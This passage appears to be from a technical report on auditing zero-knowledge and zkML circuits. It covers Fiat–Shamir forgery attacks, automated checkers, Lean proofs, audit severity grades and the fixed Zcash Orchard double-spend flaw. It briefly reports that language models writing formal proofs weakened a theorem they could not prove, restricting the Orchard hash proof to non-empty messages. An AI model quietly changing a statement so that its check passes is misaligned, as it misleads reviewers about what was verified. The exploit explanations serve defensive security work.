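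A zkSecurity researcher reported the fee flaw on 10 June, after finding it in personal research. According to Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on that flaw, developers disabled confidential transfers the next day and the whole proof program on 19 June. There are no known exploits of either flaw, and hardly anyone was using confidential transfers at the time. zkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers* (2025) describes a later review in which two consultants spent four weeks on the full system and found no serious vulnerabilities.

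Solana's engineers knew in April that the program had left values out of its hashes, but the fee flaw was not discovered until June. After finding one omission, an auditor should list the values that the hash covers for every challenge in the program. The auditor can also change each of the prover's messages in turn and confirm that every later challenge changes.

### An attack that complete hashing doesn't stop

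Hashing every message may still not make GKR secure. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that an attacker who chooses the circuit can forge a proof even when the verifier follows the Fiat–Shamir rule exactly.

Security proofs for the Fiat-Shamir transform usually rely on the random oracle model, which treats the hash function's outputs as random and unpredictable. Worldcoin's *Fiat-Shamir* states that Remainder's security rests on this model, with Poseidon as the hash function. But a circuit can compute Poseidon, so the attacker designs one that computes its own challenge.

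Suppose the circuit has two outputs and the attacker wants to prove that both are zero. The circuit uses its inputs to calculate the commitment the prover will send. It then hashes the commitment with the claimed outputs to get the challenge, say 10, and outputs 10 and 9.

The claim that both outputs are zero is false, but the verifier checks the outputs at only one random position on a line, as it did with 6 and 20. The line through 10 at position 0 and 9 at position 1 falls by 1 at each step, so its height at position 10 is 0. A line through two zeros also has height 0 there, so the false claim passes, and the prover can complete the rest of the proof honestly. This works for any challenge r, because the circuit can output r and r − 1, which are never both zero.

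Adding the circuit's description to the hash doesn't prevent this. The attacker can calculate the hash of the finished description and give it to the circuit as an input.

The attack works because a GKR prover commits only to the inputs, which lets the circuit calculate the first challenge before it produces its outputs. A PLONK-style prover also commits to the intermediate values. The challenge then depends on values that the circuit is still calculating, so the attack doesn't carry over directly.

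The paper also gives a more general version of the attack. For any circuit and any desired output, it shows how to build a second circuit that gives the same answers on every input, but for which the attacker can "prove" the desired output. Tests that compare the two circuits' answers would never reveal the difference. Most of these attacks require the attacker to design the circuit after seeing the hash function. The paper describes versions without that requirement, but they need either very deep circuits or extra assumptions about the cryptography.

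In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but the situations "highly contrived", and doubts that it will lead to practical attacks. This is reasonable when the attacker has to use someone else's circuit, but less reassuring when the attacker writes the circuit and can therefore contrive the situation.

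For World, the likely attacker is a user, but the developers write the circuit and the repaired verifiers load their own copy of it. The attack would therefore require someone at the company, or someone who had tampered with its code, to plant a malicious circuit.

In many other zkML systems, such as Lagrange's DeepProve (also in the GKR family), the provider designs the model and is also the likely attacker. If the customer accepts whatever circuit the provider sends, the provider is free to choose the circuit, as the attack requires. If the customer instead rebuilds the circuit from the public architecture with an audited compiler, the provider can use only circuits that the compiler produces, and an ordinary image classifier does not need to compute a Poseidon hash.

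Another proposed defence is to choose a hash function that is too complex for the permitted circuits to compute. This is difficult for zkML because large models need deep circuits and Poseidon's designers made it efficient to compute inside a circuit. Arnon and Yogev (2025, *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*) work on changing the transform itself so that its security doesn't depend on treating a real hash function as a random function.

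An auditor can also search the circuit for a copy of the hash function, but some circuits need one. A provider that proves a model in pieces may use another circuit to check all the proofs and combine them into one. That circuit uses the hash function to recalculate the challenges in each proof, so the auditor has to trace where every hash result goes.

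## Automated tools and machine-checked proofs

Software can do some of the checking that earlier sections described doing by hand. Some tools search a circuit for flaws, and others help a specialist prove that certain flaws are absent. Both kinds of tool have found serious flaws in zero-knowledge systems, though few of those systems run machine-learning models.

### How the tools search

A static analyser checks code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as a Circom `<--` assignment with no matching constraint. This is fast, but many of the flagged lines are harmless.

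A solver-based checker works on the equations instead. A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of equations or shows that none exist. Suppose a circuit has to calculate square roots, which many neural networks need for their normalisation layers, and that its only constraint is y × y = x in the field with the prime 97. The checker writes the circuit out twice, with one shared input and two separate outputs, and asks the solver for values such that

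y₁ × y₁ = x,  y₂ × y₂ = x,  y₁ ≠ y₂

The solver might return x = 9, y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 94, since 94 is −3 in this field. The auditor can then show the developers this false witness. If they add a range check that keeps y between 0 and 48, the query has no solution, because two different square roots of the same number always add up to 97. This result covers every input, which testing could not do in a field of realistic size.

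The repaired circuit is still wrong. For x = 2 it accepts only y = 14, because 14 × 14 = 196, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 97. In a quantised model, the output should be the rounded square root, 1. The query checked only whether the output was unique, and someone has to write a specification before a tool can check whether it is correct. Kolozyan and colleagues found that most tools look mainly for this kind of nondeterminism, and that those with wider coverage usually need hand-written conditions.

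Fuzzers run the software on generated inputs or false witnesses. A differential fuzzer compares several programs that should agree. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes one that runs the same program on many zkVMs and a reference simulator, then reports important disagreements.

### Six tools on seventy known flaws

In their July 2026 study, Kolozyan and colleagues also tested six fully automated, open-source tools for Circom on 70 real vulnerabilities from audit reports and public disclosures. They limited each run to ten minutes on a machine with eight virtual processors. They tested each vulnerability first in a small wrapper containing only the vulnerable code, and then in the full codebase if the original project still compiled.

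Together, the tools caught 32 of the 70 flaws (45.7%) in isolation and 11 of 56 (19.6%) in whole projects. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the drop because they cover different sets of flaws. Of the 56 flaws that compiled both ways, the tools caught 20 (35.7%) in isolation and 11 in whole projects.

| Root cause | Caught in isolation | Caught in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint on an input | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
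| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Bad circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Field arithmetic error | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Specification implemented wrongly | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming error | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

(The study's running text gives 20% for assigned but unconstrained values in whole projects, where its table has 2 of 5, or 40%. The table is probably right, since its column adds up to the reported total of 11.)

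The tools were best at catching the simplest mistake, a value with no constraint at all. They caught none of the design flaws, a category that would include the earlier example of a private weight commitment.

Many of the misses happened because a tool never finished. CIVER, which uses a solver, caught 20 flaws in isolation, crashed or failed on 26, ran out of time on 14, and completed its analysis but missed the flaw in only 10 cases. Circomspect, a static analyser, never ran out of time but caught just one.

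The researchers did not measure false positives, so an auditor can't tell from these figures how many false alarms to expect for each real finding. The researchers do remark that Circomspect and another tool, Ecne, were noticeably noisier than the rest.

The results also don't carry over directly to zkML, because most zkML systems don't use Circom. EZKL builds Halo2 circuits, while Remainder and DeepProve use GKR. Xue and colleagues report that an analyser for Halo2 flags unused gates, unused columns and cells that have a value but no constraint. It could detect that a quotient has no range check, but would not detect that an existing check allows values up to 1,023 when the safe limit is 624.

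Specialists can get more out of a tool than an automatic ten-minute run can. Veridise's *ZKsync Airbender Security* describes how analysts checked a zkVM using fuzzing and Picus, a solver-based checker. Picus verified 21 of 26 circuits, and the analysts found three critical soundness bugs, all since fixed.

### What practitioners use

Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed people who build or audit zero-knowledge systems. They contacted 200 and received 48 replies, from 36 developers and 12 auditors. Among developers, 79% reported using manual code review and 85% reported using interactive language models. Among auditors, both figures were 83%, but with only 12 respondents, each auditor accounts for about eight percentage points.

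The survey asked which kinds of flaw are hard to find by hand and which ones existing tools, including language models, cover adequately.

| Kind of flaw | Tools cover it adequately | Hard to find by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mistakes | 78% | 44% |
| Under-constrained circuits | 70% | 72% |
| Mismatch with the intended computation | 30% | 53% |
| Fiat–Shamir errors | 25% | 44% |
| Flaws in the proof system | 15% | 60% |
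| Misused cryptographic building blocks | 12% | 33% |
| Integration with the rest of the system | 5% | 26% |

The 70% figure for under-constrained circuits looks high compared with the measured detection rates, though those measurements excluded language models. The low figures further down matter more for zkML, because the critical flaws in World's verifiers were failures of the proof system and of integration. These flaws included accepting a proof with a part missing and never comparing two related proofs. Auditors looking for such flaws have little to rely on besides manual reading and purpose-built tests.

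Another obstacle is setup, which some 57% of developers and 45% of auditors said takes a lot of effort. Automated formal verification topped both groups' lists of missing tools.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification means proving a property mathematically and having a computer check the proof. Most recent work on zero-knowledge systems uses Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a reader need not trust whoever wrote the proof.

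For the rescaling step with a divisor of 16 and a prime of 10,007, the theorem might be:

*For all x, q and r in the field, if x = 16q + r, r is at most 15 and q is at most 624, then q is x divided by 16, rounded down.*

This theorem covers soundness, meaning that the constraints force the right quotient whatever witness a dishonest prover chooses. If the limit on q were 1,023, the theorem could not be proved, because the false quotient 685 from the earlier example would satisfy its conditions. Completeness needs a separate theorem stating that suitable values of q and r exist for every permitted input. Showing that an honest user will get a proof also requires verifying the witness generator and the prover.

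The proof still rests on things nobody has proved, known together as the trusted computing base. In the rescaling example, they could fail as follows:

| What a reader still has to trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | The model rounds to the nearest whole number, but the specification rounds down |
| Extraction of the constraints | The copy in Lean limits q to 624, but the running circuit allows 1,023 |
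| Theorem statement | The theorem assumes that q is in range, but no constraint enforces this |
| Lean's kernel | A bug lets an invalid proof pass |
| Parts outside the theorem | The lookup argument behind the range checks is unsound |

Much of the risk depends on how the circuit's constraints get into the Lean proof assistant. A program can extract them from the real circuit, but the reader must then trust that program. A person can copy them by hand, but the copy then needs testing against the original. Developers can also write the circuit in Lean from the start, which avoids any mismatch between the circuit and a copy but means rewriting existing code.

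Verification has gone furthest in zkVMs, but large gaps remain even there. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, no zkVM has an end-to-end proof. Researchers have mostly verified the constraints for individual instructions, leaving the lookup arguments, proof systems and verifiers largely unproved. The best result on a verifier, for the blockchain network ZKsync Era, proves only that the verifier matches its specification, and nobody has proved that the specification itself rejects false proofs.

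### A proof that covered less than announced

The theorem statement can itself be wrong, as it was for SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM for the RISC-V family of processors. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 instructions in Lean. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) counted complete and correct proofs for 51.

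One theorem was vacuous because a copying error made it apply only when a certain cell was both 0 and 1. That is impossible, so Lean accepted the theorem even though it proved nothing about the circuit. The instruction itself turned out to be correct, and the repair was simple.

The theorems for loading two or four bytes from memory used the wrong specification, comparing the circuit with an instruction that loads a single byte. All six theorems about load instructions also depended on unfinished proof steps, which Lean lets authors mark with "sorry". Three other instructions had no theorem.

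SP1 had a different problem with JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to an address. The address is the sum of two numbers, with the last binary digit set to zero. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 didn't set the last digit to zero and required the sum to be a multiple of four, so it couldn't prove a valid program that made this jump. The theorem assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, so it didn't cover this case. A standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it.

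This was a completeness failure, so nobody could have used it to forge a proof. Succinct's announcement had also listed several of its assumptions. But a customer who read only "62 verified instructions" would have misunderstood what Lean had checked. An auditor who receives such a proof needs to read each theorem and its assumptions.

### The Orchard circuit and Ironwood

The most ambitious proof of a single application's circuit so far covers Orchard, the Zcash payment circuit that needed an emergency fix in June 2026. Two zkSecurity consultants began a one-week audit a week after that fix. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) reports no issue that affects the security of Orchard as deployed, and calls a formal verification of the whole circuit the audit's most significant outcome.

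The consultants rebuilt the circuit in Clean, zkSecurity's framework for writing and verifying circuits in Lean. They proved soundness and completeness for the top-level circuit and everything it depends on, with no unfinished steps. The proof assumes one unproved fact, the number of points on an elliptic curve, and zkSecurity considers this assumption harmless.

The proof has two stated limits. Nothing mechanically connects the Lean circuit to the Rust code that Zcash runs. The consultants ported the circuit by hand with help from language models, and they acknowledge that they could have verified a different circuit by accident. They had reviewed the specification for the top-level circuit, but hadn't written or reviewed every specification for the smaller components.

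A port can hide a flaw. For example, Orchard uses a hash function called Sinsemilla, which processes a message piece by piece. If the message is empty, the loop never runs, and the remaining equations let the prover choose one coordinate of the result, so the soundness theorem could not be proved for empty messages. The language models avoided the problem by writing a version that accepts only messages with at least one piece.

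Orchard never hashes an empty message, so the theorem about Orchard still holds. But the Rust component accepts empty messages, and another developer who reused it because of the proof could build an insecure circuit. zkSecurity still believes the process would very probably have exposed any flaw in Orchard as a whole, and it is working on a version that a computer can check against the real Halo2 constraints.

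Zcash's developers have since applied the same approach to Ironwood, a new pool for private payments. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reports their estimate that AI had cut verification work from years to weeks. In September 2026, zkSecurity listed an engagement called "Adversarial Testing of the Ironwood Formal Verification". This engagement tests the proof itself, which makes sense after SP1 and the empty-message problem. Someone has to look for a false statement that the theorems do not rule out, or a difference between the Lean circuit and the Rust one.

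### Formal verification in zkML

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof that a complete zkML circuit computes its model. Existing work covers small parts of this problem or related problems.

Liu and colleagues, who found the IsPositive error described earlier, checked individual library circuits rather than whole networks. Xue and colleagues' certificates cover much larger circuits but don't compare those circuits with the model.

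If a provider runs its model inside a zkVM, proofs about the zkVM's instructions also apply to the inference program. The provider would still need to show that the program computes the right model. The proofs don't automatically extend to systems that borrow a zkVM's ideas. Researchers used the proof assistant ACL2 to verify the lookup tables of the zkVM Jolt. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) adapts Jolt's lookup method from processor instructions to the large arrays of numbers in neural networks, so it needs proofs of its own.

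Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) may be the nearest starting point for EZKL. It presents a tool that extracts constraints from Halo2 circuits. Nethermind found a critical bug while using the tool on a hashing circuit from Scroll. EZKL runs on a modified version of Halo2, so the tool might need changes.

Because every new model produces another circuit, a theorem about the compiler's templates would go further than a proof of any single circuit. For rescaling, let d be the divisor, L the limit on the quotient and p the prime. The quotient is always correct if

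d × L + d − 1 < p

because the sum then can't wrap around. In the earlier example, with L = 624 and p = 10,007, the condition holds for a divisor of 16 but fails for 32. A compiler that checked this condition before generating each circuit would extend one proof to every rescaling step in every model, provided that its code matched the template in the theorem.

### AI agents as auditors and provers

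Language models now do some of the auditing. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that zkSecurity's AI auditor, zkao, found a critical flaw in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The library checks pairings, which are calculations on elliptic-curve points that many proof verifiers rely on. It accepted a helper value from the prover without fully checking that the value belonged to the right set of numbers, so a dishonest prover could make any pairing check succeed. The flaw affected only programs that used this library, not OpenVM's own proof system, and the developers have fixed it.

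The researchers first scanned the code with a simple prompt, then added instructions maintained by their experts, and repeated the scans when newer models came out. zkao produced a detailed report and a small working demonstration of the flaw. People then confirmed that an attacker could exploit it, worked out which projects it affected and handled the disclosure. In the Orchard audit, zkao also flagged the empty-message problem and one other finding.

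Least Authority's *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes a seven-week project with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. In one strategy, the auditors directed the models to specific attack scenarios and selected parts of the code. They treated each result as a lead, checking whether anyone had already reported it, trying to reproduce it with test data or a working exploit, and reviewing the description and the code by hand.

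Kolozyan and colleagues' respondents trusted language models less for finding circuit and proof-system flaws than for bounded tasks such as writing demonstrations. But more than 80% of both developers and auditors expected AI auditing to outperform three quarters of security researchers within three years. The OpenVM result shows that an agent can already find a critical flaw in cryptographic code, but it does not measure how many flaws the agent misses. Running agents on the same 70 Circom flaws would allow a comparison with the older tools, although those flaws come from public reports that may be in the models' training data.

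AI agents can also write machine-checked proofs, where their mistakes are easier to contain because Lean's kernel rejects any invalid step. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translate cryptographic Rust code into Lean and use AI provers to write the proofs. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) links the growing use of formal methods in audits to improvements in such tools.

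The kernel can't check whether an agent has proved the right theorem. An agent that can't prove a statement may change it, as the language models did with Orchard's empty messages. Axiom, which develops OpenVM, used an agent to write proofs for the zkVM's hashing circuits. To guard against such changes, it used a separate program that checks the integrity of the theorems. People still had to review the specification and the extraction of the constraints.

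## What audits find and what they have missed

Audit reports grade the severity of each finding by how much damage an attacker could do and how easily. Firms use different scales, so the same flaw can be "critical" in one report and "high" in another.

### How auditors grade severity

In *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review*, Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin (2021) describe the risk scale used by their employer, the security firm NCC Group. They grade a finding's impact and exploitability separately, then combine these with other factors into an overall risk rating. A critical finding poses an immediate and easily accessible threat of total compromise. A medium finding can be either a large breach that is difficult to carry out or an easy attack on a small part of the system.

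The overall risk rating doesn't follow from a formula. One finding, in code that reads payment addresses, is rated low for both impact and exploitability but medium for overall risk. The definitions also suit ordinary software better than circuits. High impact means an attacker can read or change all the data in a system, run programs on it or gain administrator privileges. Someone who forges a proof may do none of these, so the auditor has to decide how serious a forged proof is by comparison.

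Least Authority based the ratings in its AI-assisted review of Zcash software on those of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. On OWASP's standard grid, a high-impact finding is "critical" if its likelihood is high but "medium" if its likelihood is low. The timing leak in World's phone code, which had a critical impact but a very low likelihood, would be medium on that grid. zkSecurity's (2026) report on Orchard, Zcash's payment circuit, has no "critical" grade, and its top grade is "high", for problems that may need fixing urgently.

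Public databases of known flaws often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The Orchard flaw described below scores 9.3 in its OSV entry, *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026). An attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty and without an account or a victim's help. The entry rates the damage to integrity as high and to availability as low.

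Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The scorer rated the bug's effect on availability as "low". According to the entry, the bug did not directly affect availability, though stolen or blocked funds could count as an availability problem. With a rating of "none", the score would have been 8.6 and the flaw's severity "high".

### Results from published audits

The table compares four reviews, two of World's circuits and two of Zcash software, which runs no machine-learning models. The last row is the AI-assisted review.

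| Review | Issues | Highest severity | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, iris-code circuit | 5 | Critical | Developers addressed all five, one of them partly through World's backend |
| World, MPC circuit | 9 | Critical (six issues) | Developers fixed all six critical issues |
| Zcash's NU5 upgrade, 2021 | 3 | Medium (one issue) | Developers fixed the medium issue; both low ones stayed open |
| Five Zcash code repositories, 2026 | 47 | High (six issues) | Not stated |

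The catalogue entry for Trail of Bits' review of EZKL gives no counts to add to these.

The number of issues is a poor measure of quality. World's second audit examined an unfinished verifier, and the 47 issues in the last row came from five repositories, including the full software for running a Zcash node. Only 13 of the 47, including one high-severity issue in Halo2, were in the two repositories for the Orchard circuit and the Halo2 proof library.

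Severity grades also give little information about the kind of damage a flaw does. A high-severity issue in node software might crash a server, which its operator would notice, whereas a soundness flaw can stay hidden. Most of the vulnerabilities Chaliasos and colleagues collected were soundness flaws, but the collection came from public reports and disclosures, so it can't show how common such flaws are in unaudited circuits.

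Published audits are not a random sample either. Trail of Bits publishes the reports its clients clear for release. A client may keep an embarrassing report private, or wait to publish until its developers have fixed the problems, as Least Authority advises for critical ones. Clients also choose when to be audited. A team that brings auditors in early will have more findings than one that tests its code thoroughly first, even if their circuits end up equally secure.

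Flaws that auditors miss become known only if someone else finds them later, as happened with Orchard.

### How one Zcash note could be spent twice

Orchard is a pool of private funds within Zcash. Money in the pool is held in notes, each recording an amount that belongs to an address. To spend a note, the owner publishes a nullifier, a number calculated from the note and a secret called the nullifier key. The nullifier doesn't reveal which note it belongs to. The network only checks that nobody has published the same nullifier before, so the system is safe only if each note has exactly one nullifier.

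The circuit was meant to guarantee this with a chain of calculations. It calculated a viewing key from the nullifier key, then multiplied the address's base point by the viewing key. The result had to match the public key in the address. If the spender used a false nullifier key, the viewing key would also be wrong and the result would not match.

The real calculation uses points on an elliptic curve, but ordinary numbers show the idea. Suppose the base is 5 and the true viewing key is 7, so the public key is 35. A false viewing key of 11 would give 55 instead, so the circuit should reject it.

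The Halo2 component that did this multiplication worked in stages. The long middle stage used a faster formula for adding points and had its own copy of the base in every row. A constraint required these copies to equal one another, but none required them to equal the real base. According to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, a post on the Zcash community forum, a dishonest prover could therefore use the real base in the other stages and any base in the middle one.

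Suppose the false key of 11 splits into 1 for the outer stages and 10 for the middle one. The prover needs a middle base B for which 1 × 5 + 10 × B = 35, so B has to be 3. Each false key needs its own B:

| Viewing key | Correct product | Base used in the middle stage | Circuit's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (true) | 35 | 5 | 35 |
| 11 (false) | 55 | 3 | 1 × 5 + 10 × 3 = 35 |
| 13 (false) | 65 | 2 | 3 × 5 + 10 × 2 = 35 |

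This is just as easy with curve points, because the prover knows the multiplier and can divide by it. Each false nullifier key produces a new nullifier, so the prover could spend the same note repeatedly.

OSV describes a second attack that used the same gap to steal notes. The viewing key also depends on the key that authorises spending, so a thief could substitute their own spending key. The thief would need the details of the victim's note, which they could get by breaking into a software wallet. Some owners keep their spending keys on a separate hardware device to guard against such a break-in, but the flaw would have bypassed that protection.

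The developers had made a small mistake in the code by calling `assign_advice` instead of `copy_advice`. Both functions write a value into a cell, but only `copy_advice` adds a copy constraint. The developers fixed the mistake by using `copy_advice` in the first row of the middle stage. The existing constraint then carried the correct base to all the other rows.

### Which audits covered the circuit

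Orchard went live on 31 May 2022 as part of a Zcash upgrade called NU5. Electric Coin Co., which then developed Zcash, had hired two firms to review the upgrade. Its announcement, *NU5 security assessments complete*, said that "no serious or critical issues were found in either audit". A reader could easily take this to mean that both firms had checked the circuit and found nothing.

Only one of the two firms had the circuit in its scope. Alimi and colleagues, from NCC Group, reviewed the specification, the elliptic-curve code and much of the surrounding software, but their scope section excludes the "circuit" part of the Orchard code, so their conclusion that they had detected no serious issue did not cover the constraints. The other firm, QEDIT, worked intermittently from 21 April to 24 September 2021 and reviewed the Halo2 proof system, the cryptographic building blocks and the implementation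 of the circuit. Electric Coin Co.'s announcement means that QEDIT reported nothing serious there, so its review missed the flaw.

A later audit could also give the impression that the circuit had been checked again. Das and Richter, of Least Authority, reviewed an extension of Orchard that QEDIT was developing. They looked at the differences between the extended code and the original, but excluded the circuit because it had been "reviewed independently".

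The AI-assisted review in the table came closest to the discovery. Over seven weeks, Least Authority ran slightly older models on the Orchard and Halo2 code, among other repositories, focusing particularly on soundness. It sent its final reports on 29 May. Late that evening, Taylor Hornby reported the flaw to Zcash's engineers, who had evidently not heard of it from Least Authority.

Hornby is a security researcher who used to work for Electric Coin Co. and was one of the people NCC Group prepared its 2021 report for. Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash development, hired him in April 2026 to look for vulnerabilities. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, which he co-wrote, he used Claude Opus 4.8 for a highly targeted review of the Orchard circuit and found the flaw the day after the model's release. With the model's help, he then wrote a complete exploit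 that created counterfeit coins on a private test network.

The newer model may partly explain why Hornby found the flaw. Least Authority points out that its own project ended one day after Opus 4.8 came out. Hornby also knew Zcash well and aimed the model at a much smaller target. QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that the same model missed the flaw in three out of four broader runs. If the figure is right, the choice of target mattered as well as the model.

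According to QuillAudits, human reviewers missed the flaw because each part of the multiplication code looks correct on its own, and the gap shows only when someone traces the base point back to its source. The constraint that kept the copies equal probably made the gap harder to spot, since a reviewer checking whether the base was constrained would have found a constraint. Ordinary tests didn't catch the flaw because an honest prover always fills in the real base.

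### The repair

Zcash's engineers couldn't publish a corrected circuit right away, because anyone who compared the old and new code would have learned how to forge coins before the network had upgraded. They first released an update that made the network reject all Orchard transactions, without revealing why. About a day later, a second upgrade introduced the corrected circuit and reopened the pool. The second upgrade had to be a hard fork, a rule change that everyone running the network has to adopt, because a new circuit has a new verifying key.

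Published accounts date the repair to 1, 2 or 3 June because some count the first step and others the second, and both happened close to midnight in North America.

| Step | Mountain time | Eastern time | UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard disabled | 1 June, about 21:30 | 1 June, about 23:30 | 2 June, about 03:30 |
| Orchard reopened with the new circuit | 2 June, 22:05 | 3 June, 00:05 | 3 June, 04:05 |

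*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* says the fix was deployed on 1 June and the response was completed on 2 June, which is consistent with Mountain time. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) uses UTC and dates the same steps to 2 and 3 June.

Shielded Labs disclosed the details on 4 June. The entry in GitHub's advisory database, which OSV reproduces, didn't appear until 6 July, and the flaw's official catalogue number followed on 17 July (OSV, *CVE-2026-54496*, 2026). An auditor relying on an automated check against these databases, like the one Least Authority ran on World's libraries, would have received no warning in June.

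### Whether anyone exploited it

There is no evidence that anyone forged a spend, but no one can tell from the blockchain, because a forged spend leaves a valid proof and a nullifier that looks like any other.

Zcash does have one safeguard, the turnstile, which tracks how much money enters and leaves each pool. Suppose honest users put 100 coins into Orchard, and an attacker forges 30 more and withdraws them. The turnstile shows 70 coins left in the pool, while honest users still hold notes worth 100. Nothing looks wrong until they try to withdraw more than 70 and the network refuses.

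The turnstile therefore limits the damage to the rest of Zcash, since nobody can take more out of Orchard than went in. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* correctly states that the total supply is intact. But the turnstile check would also have passed if the attacker had withdrawn those 30 coins, so it is weak evidence that nobody forged any.

Shielded Labs considers exploitation unlikely because expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for years, few people had the skills to find it, and the engineers fixed it within days of its discovery. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on guesses about what attackers knew, and Shielded Labs advises users not to rely on its assessment. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, regards being unable to know whether anyone exploited the flaw as a fundamental weakness of blockchains.

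The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that Ironwood, the replacement pool, went live on 28 July, that Orchard now allows only withdrawals, and that the price of Zcash's currency had fallen by more than 50% after the disclosure. Withdrawals from Orchard could reveal a shortage, but they might not. For example, suppose a pool held 100 honest coins and a forger withdrew 30. If the owners of 30 honest coins had lost their keys, the 70 coins left in the pool would cover everyone else's withdrawals, and the forgery would go undetected.

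A turnstile counts the coins that enter and leave a pool. A zkML provider that exploited a similar flaw would face no equivalent check, because there is no running total that false model outputs would change.

### A similar flaw in a zkVM

Released zkVMs have also had missing constraints. In 2025, RISC Zero disclosed CVE-2025-52484, a missing constraint in the circuit for its zkVM. Many processor instructions read two numbers from separate storage slots, called registers. The flaw let a dishonest prover make the circuit treat the two as the same number. For example, an instruction to find the remainder of 17 divided by 5 should return 2, but it would return 0 if the circuit treated the two numbers as equal. The flaw affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, and RISC Zero fixed it in version 2.1.0.

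### How much a clean review should reassure

zkSecurity's audit after the repair gave the deployed Orchard circuit a clean result, but the consultants had only a week. They concentrated on the riskiest code and warned that a lack of findings in any area is no guarantee. At the client's request, they also left out some Halo2 components that Orchard doesn't use, including a circuit for the hash function SHA-256 that is known to have serious soundness flaws.

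They did find that a second multiplication component could mislead other developers. A developer can pass one secret number to two multiplications and expect both to use it, but no constraint requires them to. In zkSecurity's demonstration, the circuit accepted a proof that multiplied one point by 5 and the other by 11. Orchard is unaffected because it never relies on the two numbers being equal.

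A simple calculation gives a sense of how far a clean review should lower the estimated risk. It needs two inputs, and both of the following are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements:

- Before the review, there is a 30% chance that the circuit contains a critical flaw.
- If there is one, the reviewers have a 70% chance of catching it.

Out of 1,000 such circuits, 300 would have a critical flaw and 700 wouldn't. The reviewers would catch 210 of the flawed circuits and miss 90. So 790 circuits would get a clean report, and 90 of those, or about 11%, would still be flawed.

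Suppose a second team reviews those 790 circuits, and its chance of catching a flaw doesn't depend on what the first team missed. It catches 63 of the remaining 90 flawed circuits and misses 27. That leaves 727 circuits with two clean reports, and about 4% of those circuits are flawed.

Real reviewers tend to read the same documentation, use similar tools and look for similar mistakes. Suppose that neither team would ever notice 60 of the original 300 flaws, and that each team catches seven-eighths of the other 240. The first team still catches 210, but the 90 it misses now include all 60 that neither team would notice. The second team catches only about 26 of the other 30. About 64 flawed circuits remain among the 764 with two clean reports, so the risk is about 8%, roughly double the earlier figure.

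The result also depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. The next table keeps the 30% starting risk and assumes independent reviews.

| Chance of catching a flaw | Risk after one clean review | Risk after two |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 19% |
| 50% | 18% | 10% |
| 70% | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.4% |

The first row matches QuillAudits' figure for the broad AI runs, one success in four. At that rate, even two runs that found nothing would be weak evidence that a circuit has no flaws. Nobody has measured this rate for human auditors, partly because researchers would need a set of circuits whose flaws they knew but the auditors didn't.

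A review that excludes the circuit cannot catch a flaw in it, so it leaves the risk at 30%. Under these assumptions, someone who read in 2021 that two audits of NU5 had found nothing serious might have put the risk of a critical flaw in the Orchard circuit at 4%, but would have put it at 11% after checking the scope of each audit.

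## What an audit report certifies

Least Authority prints a footer on every page of its World reports stating that the audit "makes no statements or warranties and is for discussion purposes only". zkSecurity heads its public list of reports "Best-effort security assessments" and adds that the list is incomplete. Its *Audit of Silent Protocol Circuits*, from a two-week review in 2023, reminds readers that audits are "not a guarantee of perfect security".

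Least Authority's disclaimer can't be literally true, because the reports contain dozens of statements, some precise enough to check against a single line of code. The disclaimer is probably meant to limit the firm's liability to readers, and it doesn't affect whether a given finding is correct. To judge that, a reader has to look at how the auditors worded each conclusion and what they assumed.

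### "Did not identify" and "resolved"

In the first World audit, Least Authority wrote: "We did not identify any missing constraints in the circuit." This means that two people examined one commit over eight weeks and noticed no missing constraint. The statement would still be true if someone found one tomorrow, so it doesn't establish that the circuit is sound, as a proof would.

Some conclusions also hold only under certain conditions. Least Authority considered whether a malicious user could crash World's server by sending malformed data. It concluded that the audited code was safe from such crashes because each request ran in its own thread, a separate strand of the program, so only the attacker's request would fail. A company that used the library in a program where requests shared a thread would not have that protection. The developers later made the verification function catch all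 such errors, so World no longer depends on separate threads.

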